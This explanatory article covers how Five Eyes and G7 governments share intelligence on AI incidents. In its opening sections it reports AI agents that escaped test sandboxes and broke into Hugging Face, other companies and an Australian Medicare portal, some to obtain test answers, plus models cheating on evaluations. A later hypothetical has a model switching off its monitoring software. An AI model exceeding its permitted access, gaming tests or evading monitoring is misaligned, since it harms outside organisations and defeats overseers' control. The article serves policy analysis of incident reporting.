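# Intelligence sharing on AI incidents: the Five Eyes, the G7 and the question of including rival states

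## AI incidents and how governments learn of them

Intelligence sharing on AI incidents is the exchange of information between governments about serious failures, misuse and dangerous abilities of advanced AI systems. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes serious harm or breaks safety limits. States have warned one another for decades about nuclear accidents, epidemics and terrorist plots, and much of the thinking about AI draws on those arrangements. Until recently there were few real AI incidents to study. In the summer of 2026, several American companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems, and in September Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. Some governments heard of these events before the public did, some heard weeks after the company concerned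 did, and some learned from the press.

Most warnings of this kind would pass through two groups of allied states. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose agencies routinely exchange secret material. The G7 is a summit group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the European Union also takes part. It has no intelligence agencies of its own. A rival state is one that another state treats as a strategic competitor. For the Five Eyes and the G7, this mainly means China and Russia. China is the harder case because Chinese companies build models close in capability to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and could suffer or cause the same kinds of incident.

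### The break-ins of 2026

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an internal test that OpenAI was running in July 2026 to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block such work in its public products and confined the models to a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the models escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

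Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach on 16 July, as KQED reported, and OpenAI identified the AI agents behind it as its own five days later. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and by the next day the company had found three cases in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. In each case, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a mock break-in with a hidden piece of information as the prize. The model was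 told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm whose environment Anthropic was using. Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, then told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

In September Anthropic corrected this account. Its staff had found a fourth case, from January 2026, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation group. The July search had missed it, so they widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it had blamed mostly an operational failure, since the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. After closer study it concluded that the models had explained away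 good evidence that the targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly, though they had not concealed their actions or pursued aims of their own.

Irregular also tested models for other laboratories. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Irregular, the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were one issue, and it told the companies in late July. The breaches became public separately. Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a security test. The *Wall Street Journal* reported Google's three cases in mid-September. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model stopped each time and that Google made sure the three entities knew (TechCentral.ie, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). According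 to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), nearly two months passed before the public learned of Google's cases, and then only because the newspaper had asked for comment.

### Incidents, near misses and precursor signals

Whether anyone has to report such an event depends on how the law classifies it, and the terms are unsettled. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a test machine having an open internet connection while the model happened to stay with its task. A precursor signal is evidence that a serious incident has become more likely. METR published such evidence a few months before July, reporting that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Anthropic later produced more by rebuilding one of its cases as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that case, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of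 runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, uses a simpler pair of terms in the definitions it published in 2024. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses are therefore hazards, as are many of the circumstances that precursor signals indicate.

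The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association through which Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of findings among companies, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets a set threshold, and it generally runs one way, from company to state. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. The Forum warns against assuming that a state that receives reports can also act on them.

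The Forum wants companies to share near misses and precursor signals voluntarily and to be required to report only clearly defined incidents. It argues that broader duties would overwhelm authorities with reports and make companies wary of talking freely. Arnold and Llerena want the duty to cover whatever is most likely to change a government's understanding of the risk, including unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards that have not yet hurt anyone. The Forum's preference deserves some caution because its members are the companies that would have to report. A stronger objection is that the excess of reports it fears has not occurred. According to Fischer and Presta, no break-out so far has clearly met the American states' reporting threshold.

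### Four kinds of content

Information about an incident varies widely in sensitivity. A bare warning contains little more than the fact that something has happened and what others might check, but it can be very useful. OpenAI's statement of 21 July left out most technical detail, yet it was enough for Anthropic to start looking and to find three cases of its own within three days.

The technical cause explains why an incident happened, for example because a connection was left open or a model reasoned its way past the evidence. Knowing the cause helps other developers fix the same fault, but it takes time to establish and the first explanation may be wrong. A government that had passed on Anthropic's explanation of 30 July would have had to correct it in September, whereas a warning to check whether test environments were sealed would still have been correct. OpenAI made the opposite mistake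 in Australia, where it withheld its preliminary findings until it had finished its investigation, and later apologised. A short early notice followed by a fuller report avoids both problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest this approach for cases where rapid reporting would interfere with containment.

An exploitable vulnerability is a flaw in software that anyone who knows of it can use in an attack until the software's owners repair it. The OpenAI agents left their sandbox through a previously unknown one. The Forum's members share information on vulnerabilities, threats and what they call capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Their agreement allows recipients to use this information only for safety and security.

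Secret intelligence about another state's AI is the most closely held of the four. It might concern a failed test in a foreign laboratory or a military system that has behaved unpredictably. Classification rules govern it because passing it on may reveal how an agency obtained it. A single document can mix all four, and someone must then separate them before deciding who may see each part.

### Legal duties to report

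The two main laws in force are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. The details for California below come from the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
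| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the code adds fixed periods | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority |
| Onward to other governments | Possible to non-EU countries under a confidentiality agreement | To the US federal government; the law mentions no foreign government |

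Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily stop it. California sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

Some 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth requires both deception of the developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, and a demonstrated rise in catastrophic risk. Officials could hardly establish any of this without the information a report is supposed to supply. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois'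 SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Foreign governments would not directly receive even a report that met California's threshold. On the state's form, a company gives the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short, plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The report is exempt from public-records requests. The state may send it to the federal government after weighing trade secrets and national security, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and the legislature a yearly summary with anonymised figures. British or Japanese officials would depend on the federal government to pass anything on, and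 no federal law clearly requires companies to report break-outs to the federal government. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits.

The European rules go further. The code of practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By late November, officials were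 considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic for December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which cites Bloomberg. The Commission said it had only asked questions and was assessing the answers.

It is unclear whether the companies had to report the summer's events. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so specialists doubt that it covers them, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A Commission official said the Act can apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market. The meaning of "serious" is also disputed. The Act's definition covers death or injury, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity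 breaches but is not binding.

The EU, however, has a clearer legal basis than California for sharing reports abroad. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and the member states share information with third countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. They have the United States in mind and say it would be a missed opportunity if it did not make the investment. The article covers allies and rivals alike, but in practice the need for a confidentiality agreement is the obstacle to sharing.

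### Voluntary reports and government testing

Since the reporting duties are narrow, most of what governments learned about AI incidents in 2026 came from companies that chose to tell them. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers began two days later. Companies also report misuse by their customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in fields from cyberattacks to biological misuse. It says that the company shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate", which the company decides for itself.

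Pre-release testing gives a government earlier knowledge, provided that the developer gives it access. Access can differ widely even among close partners. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of spring 2026, the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without obtaining access, while the UK AI Security Institute was the only public body to have tested it directly. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to one of its models. The UK institute is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, so its findings belong to the British state from the start.

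Such a body can produce an incident itself. On 4 August the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. According to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), the testers counted 19 actions across seven models that clearly went beyond the limits of the exercise, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and found no evidence of real-world harm. They had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published its article five days after the institute's report. When a company or an institute publishes a report, it in effect warns rival states too. Governments still have to decide whether to tell those states anything before publication, or anything that the published version leaves out.

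Some experts want a permanent body to collect and distribute such reports. The usual model is the information sharing and analysis centre, which banks, electricity companies and other industries have used for years to pool reports of cyber threats, often with government agencies taking part. The White House proposed one for AI in its action plan of July 2025, aimed at threats to critical infrastructure. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. Dedicated systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth for value relative to cost. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells testing to laboratories and governments, and they disclose this commercial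 interest. The Anthropic and Google cases took place in Irregular's environments. Such a centre would mainly connect companies with their own government, and whether foreign governments could use it would depend on terms that its founders have yet to write.

The remaining route is espionage. Intelligence agencies can intercept a foreign laboratory's communications or recruit someone who works there, and so learn of a failure that neither the company nor its government has admitted. This may be the only route when a rival state wants to hide an incident. China has reporting rules for its own companies, but those reports don't help Australia or Britain unless China shares them. Espionage leaves few public traces, and none of the 2026 cases is publicly known to have been discovered this way.

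### Companies usually know first

The Australian case documents the delay most precisely, because the government later released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the chronology. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, after the company reviewed billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the agent read patient records.

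The email went unread for almost 36 hours. On 15 September, 88 days after the break-in, the agency's staff confirmed the flaw and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, reported the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate. Australia takes part in the Five Eyes' signals intelligence through the directorate. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute heard four days later. Most of the delay, 83 days, came before any Australian official could have known about the break-in. The last nine days of delay occurred within the government, and faster reporting by OpenAI would not have shortened them.

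The European Union had the strongest reporting law of any government involved but was not much better informed. In November Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon that her officials had received incident reports from the companies but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. They had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said this was because the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A government that wants to warn an ally or a rival about an AI incident will usually have to start from what a company has noticed and chosen to report.

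## How the Five Eyes share and restrict information about AI

The Five Eyes alliance is the closest thing governments have to an automatic way of sharing information about an AI incident. The alliance grew out of wartime codebreaking. Its founding rule is that the members' signals intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications, share what they collect unless they have a reason to withhold it. This rule covers only part of what governments know about AI. It applies to an intercepted message from a Chinese laboratory, for example, but not to an email from OpenAI to an American official.

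### The UKUSA agreement

During the Second World War the US Army and Navy each worked with British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand codebreakers, according to *UKUSA Agreement Release*, a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. On 5 March 1946 Britain and the United States signed a peacetime agreement, now known as UKUSA. They extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. It was so secret that Gough Whitlam, Australia's prime minister, learned of it only in 1973. NSA and its British counterpart, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), published the text in 2010. The released papers cover 1940 to 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), and the current terms remain secret.

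The file published as NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) contains a revision, informally agreed by officials of the two agencies by October 1956, that sets different rules for results and methods. The two sides exchange all results, including intercepted messages, decrypted texts and translations, except those that one side excludes with the other's agreement. Either side may withhold information about methods when its "special interests" require it, but it must notify the other and describe what it is withholding well enough to convey its significance. An appendix commits both agencies to supply intercepts and finished reports "continuously, currently, and without request". Sharing without request matters for AI incidents because a government can't easily request a report on a failure it doesn't know about.

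The presumption of sharing did not originally mean that all five countries received everything. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties to the agreement, although it did not treat them as outsiders either. NSA and GCHQ agreed to give them only the technical material relevant to their tasks, and neither agency would give them the other's reports without the other's consent. Australia's centre in Melbourne was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation under GCHQ's technical control. It was to have complete exchanges with NSA on agreed tasks, but either could withhold material at its discretion in special circumstances. Practice has probably changed a good deal in seventy years.

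Under its 1956 terms, the UKUSA agreement would cover a good deal of intelligence about Chinese AI but very little about American AI. It governs intelligence from foreign communications, and it counts every country as foreign except the United States and the members of the Commonwealth. It therefore covers a Chinese developer's messages but not OpenAI's, so Australia had no reason to expect an alert under UKUSA about the break-in at its Medicare portal. The agreement also doesn't cover what an informant inside a laboratory tells the CIA, which is shared under other arrangements.

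Another clause forbids giving intercepted information to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other party consents. The drafters presumably wanted to stop agencies from favouring their own countries' firms. The clause could be awkward for AI, because the organisations best placed to fix a dangerous flaw are often competitors of the company whose messages revealed it.

### Markings, originator control and sanitised versions

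Whether a particular report reaches an ally depends on more detailed national rules, of which the American ones are the best documented. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, had released its rules after a freedom of information request. The main directive, ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, distinguishes disclosure, which means showing intelligence to a foreign official, from release, which means letting that official keep a copy. An allied minister might therefore be shown a page about a dangerous AI model without getting a copy for technical staff to study.

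A releasability marking is a label on a classified document that says which countries may see it. "REL TO" precedes a list of approved countries, and "FVEY" stands for all five members. "RELIDO" leaves that decision to a trained disclosure officer in whichever American agency holds the document. Since June 2010, American agencies have treated new documents with no control marking as if they were marked "RELIDO". "NOFORN" excludes all foreign readers, including the closest allies. Only the agency that applied a marking can approve its removal.

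Originator control is the rule that a recipient may not pass intelligence on without the consent of the state or agency that supplied it. American agencies apply it with the marking ORCON, which, according to ODNI guidance, lets the originator track a report and supervise its distribution. The rule applies more generally between governments. ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* bars American agencies from releasing what they obtained from another government unless that government has consented. The agencies must also be confident that a recipient will protect American material about as well as they do and will not pass it on without approval. NSA could not, for example, forward a British report on an AI model to Canada without British consent. States share more freely because of this rule, but it also lets every supplier veto who else receives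 a warning.

A sanitised version is a report rewritten to carry its warning without revealing how the information was obtained. American agencies call such a passage a tearline. According to a 2012 directive quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), tearlines give the substance of a more secret report without identifying sensitive sources or methods, and authors should write them for the broadest possible readership. Tearlines suit many AI warnings. If a foreign model escaped through a fault in widely used testing software, allies need to know about the software but not whose model it was. Sanitising works less well when only a few engineers knew about a failure, because even a one-line warning could show the laboratory that someone was reading its messages.

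### From an intercept to a foreign reader

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages between engineers at a Chinese developer. The engineers write that an unreleased model switched off the software monitoring it during a test and ran unobserved for several hours. An official at Australia's AI safety institute is one of the people who could use this information.

The raw messages may reach GCHQ and the Australian Signals Directorate without anyone asking for them. But they are useful only once an analyst has translated them and recognised what they describe. An analyst who knows a lot about the Chinese military but little about machine learning could easily mistake the incident for a routine software fault, and the report would go no further.

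If the NSA analyst does write a report, they must then decide how to mark it. The interception may depend on a weakness that the developer could fix in an afternoon, which is a good reason to choose NOFORN. The directive tells agencies to keep restrictive markings to a minimum and to separate the releasable parts where feasible. Even so, analysts have an incentive to restrict too much, because sharing too much may lose them a source and they will seldom hear about the consequences of sharing too little.

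Suppose also that the CIA has an informant who confirms the story. A report combining the two accounts needs the CIA's consent before it can go abroad. Agencies generally answer routine requests within seven working days. They must justify a refusal in writing and consider any alternative wording the requester proposes. The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes that the agencies cannot. If Japan supplied one paragraph of the report, it must also consent.

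The report then goes to Canberra over secure networks or through a liaison officer, an official whom one agency posts to another. Under the 1956 revision, NSA and GCHQ each kept a senior liaison officer in the other's country. These officers normally had free access to the parts of the host agency that produced intelligence, except areas holding material that could not be exchanged. A liaison officer can notice that something is missing and ask for it.

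In Canberra, the Signals Directorate decides who needs to read the report. The official at the safety institute may lack a security clearance or a secure terminal. The directorate cannot remove NSA's markings, so it asks NSA for a sanitised version and waits again. Australia's own procedures can add to the delay, as they did in the Medicare case. If the institute then wants to warn an Australian hospital, an AI developer or a colleague in Singapore, it needs NSA's consent unless the sanitised version already permits that sharing.

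Two routine requests that each take the full seven working days would add almost three weeks. ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* allows the head of an agency to override the markings when the normal rules would take too long to respond to an imminent threat. Such threats include danger to allied civilians or to a friendly country's critical infrastructure within the next 24 hours. The agency must release as little information as possible, sanitise it as far as practical and tell the originator afterwards, within 24 hours if it can and within 30 days at the latest.

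An AI agent shutting down a hospital network would meet this test, but a laboratory result suggesting that the next model might be able to do so would not. Precursor signals like this would therefore normally go through the slow route, even though they give governments the most time to prepare.

### What "Five Eyes" refers to

The name "Five Eyes" covers several groups of officials who handle different kinds of information. The central group is the five signals intelligence agencies: the NSA, GCHQ, the Australian Signals Directorate, Canada's Communications Security Establishment and New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau. They have published almost nothing about what they collect on foreign AI.

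The cybersecurity agencies advise companies and the public and exchange technical information about attacks. In Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, they are branches of the signals intelligence agencies. The United States has two, a directorate within the NSA and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Those who warn companies therefore often work in the same organisation as those who intercept messages, which should make it easier to turn a secret report into public advice.

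Defence researchers work together through The Technical Cooperation Program, which has included projects on military uses of AI. Defence officials meet separately on digital technology at the Combined Digital Leadership Summit, which Defence Stories describes in *From planning to action* (2026). Neither is publicly known to be used for exchanging reports of AI incidents.

The ministers responsible for home affairs, borders and policing meet each year at the Five Country Ministerial. They set priorities and leave the daily exchange of intelligence to the agencies. Officials also meet in smaller policy groups, including the Ottawa 5. That group discusses ransomware, supply chains and emerging technology, according to the Foreign Interference Commission's *Inventory of ongoing Canada-UK bilateral and multilateral engagement on national security issues*.

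### What the members did about AI in 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies signed a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to change both attack and defence within months. They wrote that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. They advised company leaders to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported equipment, restrict who can reach critical systems and rehearse their response to a breach. The agencies acknowledged that this advice was not new but said it had become more urgent.

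The statement is public advice. It describes the agencies' partnership as "deep and transparent" and stresses the importance of sharing information on cyber threats, but it mentions no AI incident and names no model. The six agencies almost certainly discussed what the models could do before agreeing on such a specific forecast. They may have compared secret test results or relied on what companies had already published.

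The security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August, a month after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the "massive acceleration in the capacity to cause harm" through AI had dominated the talks, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime*. The official text, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), has three paragraphs on AI. The ministers promised to work more closely with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models", access that American companies and the American government largely control. They discussed which characteristics of a model might warrant extra government scrutiny and compared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis.

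The discussion of model characteristics could matter more for warnings than the other items. If the five governments agreed on a list of these characteristics, each would know which test results its partners wanted to hear about. They have not published such a list, and the communiqué does not commit anyone to exchange incident reports, set a deadline or name a contact point.

The Medicare break-in shows how little these meetings depended on current knowledge of incidents. It happened three days before the June statement, but the Australian government still did not know about it when Burke welcomed his colleagues to Sydney, and no public evidence suggests that any of them did either.

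Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), published on 13 October, contains the clearest reference to an intelligence channel for AI. The two governments said they would improve their information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They also planned regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of frontier models, and said they would explore coordinated testing and staff exchanges between their safety institutes. The partnership builds on one from May 2024. The Logic's *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI* reported an earlier statement by Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. After the 2023 Bletchley summit, the first international summit on AI safety, she said Britain would share information about its tests and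 their results with Canada, and pointed out that both countries belonged to the Five Eyes.

The October text is a plan, and the governments did not specify what counts as sensitive, how quickly to share a report or whether the other three members would receive it. Both safety institutes belong to civilian departments, so they would probably need the signals agencies or another cleared body to carry their most sensitive reports. Britain also made an AI security pact with Australia in May (DSIT, *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, 2026). Links between pairs of countries can develop faster than an arrangement among all five, but a warning can then reach some members and not others.

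Open sources do not show whether any Five Eyes agency has sent another a report of an AI incident. It is not publicly known whether the FBI told anyone abroad about the Hugging Face break-in, how many reports have been withheld, or whether anyone has used the emergency procedure for an AI threat. The lack of evidence proves little either way, because a successful exchange about a Chinese laboratory would leave no public trace. The Federation of American Scientists noted that relations between intelligence agencies are among the least documented parts of American intelligence policy.

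### Company secrets and unequal partners

Much of the most useful information about frontier models belongs to companies. A developer that lets a safety institute test an unreleased model expects the institute to keep the results from competitors, and perhaps from other governments. When Donelan promised to share test information with Canada, she declined to say which models Britain was testing, citing commercial sensitivity. Marking information for sharing within the Five Eyes does not remove a duty of confidentiality to a company. To be able to warn allies, governments would have to include that right in their testing agreements beforehand.

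The engineers who could judge whether a failure is serious mostly work at companies, universities and safety institutes, and many lack the clearance to read secret reports. Governments could ease this problem without a new treaty by clearing a few specialists in each country and writing a sanitised version of each report at the same time as the original.

The members also contribute very unequally. The United States dominates the alliance's intelligence, and American companies develop most of the frontier models. Britain has GCHQ and the most experienced safety institute, so it can offer something in return. Australia, Canada and New Zealand have less to offer. This matters because the ODNI criteria list "commensurate information or services" among the benefits for which American officials may release intelligence. The smaller members can still contribute their own tests, and reports of what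 foreign AI agents have done on their networks. After the Medicare case, Australia had information of this kind that its allies would have wanted.

### When allies stop sharing

An ally can restrict intelligence over a political dispute, even with a fellow member of the Five Eyes. In February 1985 New Zealand, which was barring nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships, refused a visit by the American destroyer USS *Buchanan*. The United States cut off much of the intelligence it had been supplying and in 1986 suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty. Australia went on sharing its own intelligence but could not freely pass on American material. Membership gave New Zealand some protection, since it remained within UKUSA and signals cooperation continued. But according to leaked American diplomatic cables, the United States restored the full relationship only in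 2009.

Ukraine's case moved much faster. On 5 March 2025 John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Kyiv after a public quarrel between the two countries' presidents. The pause ended on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia. The case shows how quickly a supplier can stop sharing, but not that Washington would treat Britain or Canada the same way, because Ukraine is a partner and not a member of the Five Eyes. British newspapers also reported that Washington had told allies not to pass American-derived intelligence to Ukraine. If they were right, originator control extended the pause to intelligence that other countries already held.

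In late 2025 allies reportedly restricted what they shared with the United States. CNN reported in November that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, because it considered American strikes on such boats illegal and did not want to be complicit. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the story false, and the British government declined to discuss intelligence matters, so the evidence is weaker than in the other two cases. In October the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they gave the Americans. The Netherlands is outside the Five Eyes but works closely with its members.

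The Caribbean dispute, if the report is correct, was about how intelligence would be used, not whether it would be kept secret, and AI could produce similar disputes. Details of how a model broke into a network can help defenders fix the weakness or help another agency carry out an attack. A British official who objected to their use in an attack would have reason to withhold them even from an ally with excellent security.

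Canada is already trying to depend less on the United States for intelligence. Wark's *Beyond the Five Eyes* reports that over about 18 months it has made agreements with other countries on protecting classified information. Wark attributes this partly to worries about the politicisation of American intelligence, and says that Canada does not want to damage its existing ties. For AI, such agreements can replace only part of what the United States provides. Britain and Canada can exchange their own test results without asking Washington, but they need access to the models to run the tests, and American companies own most of those models.

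## How the G7 and its partners exchange warnings about AI

Japan, France, Germany, Italy and the European Union are outside the Five Eyes, but they regularly meet the United States as a group at the G7. In 2026, G7 members began to discuss warnings about AI incidents and agreed that they should share more. By early December they had not announced an incident channel, meaning an agreed line and procedure for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident.

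The G7 has no founding treaty, headquarters or permanent secretariat. Each calendar year, one member holds the presidency, sets the agenda and runs the meetings with its own civil servants. France held the presidency in 2026 and the United States follows in 2027. The leaders meet at an annual summit. Ministers for finance, foreign affairs, digital policy and other subjects meet separately in "tracks", each with its own working groups. The members adopt joint texts by consensus, but these texts are not legally binding.

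The G7 has no agreement like UKUSA. Members that exchange secrets do so under bilateral agreements or, in the case of Britain, Canada and the United States, through the Five Eyes. If Japanese officials discovered that an AI agent was breaking into power companies, they would have no G7 duty officer to call. They would have to contact the other governments separately or use a working group that might not meet for weeks.

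### The Rapid Response Mechanism

The G7 can run a permanent information exchange when its members want one. At their June 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, the leaders created the Rapid Response Mechanism to deal with foreign interference in democracies, such as covert propaganda and the intimidation of exiles. Each member names an official, called a focal point, to send and receive information for its government. A unit in Canada's foreign ministry coordinates the network whichever country holds the presidency, which compensates for the G7's lack of a secretariat. Several other countries, including Australia and New Zealand, also take part.

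The Canadian unit works largely from public material. If it notices fake accounts spreading the same false story about an election, it can send its analysis to the focal points, who check whether those accounts are active in their own countries. The governments can then compare findings and decide whether to respond together. In September 2025, for example, the members jointly condemned attempts by Iran's intelligence services to kill, kidnap and harass opponents abroad.

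Much of the Rapid Response Mechanism's design would suit AI incidents. Named contacts and a permanent coordinator cost little, and officials can exchange public or unclassified material without a treaty on protecting secrets. The harder problem is that the mechanism deals with hostile acts by outsiders, chiefly Russia, China and Iran, and every member gains from exposing those acts. American companies' models caused the best-known AI incidents of 2026, so a similar network for AI would have required the United States to report on its own firms to governments that might investigate them.

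### The Hiroshima process

The G7's earlier work on advanced AI was public. Japan began the Hiroshima AI Process during its 2023 presidency, and by the end of that year the members had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Among other things, the code asks developers to share information and report incidents responsibly to one another and to governments.

The OECD runs a reporting framework, opened in February 2025, that lets companies describe how they follow the code. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026), 19 organisations answered in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025, and 31 answered the revised version published in October 2026. The number of Japanese companies stayed at seven.

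In these reports, companies explain how they look for risks and how they would handle an incident. This helps outsiders compare developers but does not alert them when something goes wrong. The framework reaches many more people than a confidential channel would, because anyone can read the published answers, including officials in Beijing. The Friends Group, a set of governments that support the process, had 70 members by August 2026, counting the European Union.

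The G7 digital and technology ministers praised the revised framework when they met in Paris on 29 May 2026. Their *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) also includes plans for talks on making national methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. It mentions design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and misuse by malicious actors, but not loss of control or the reporting of incidents.

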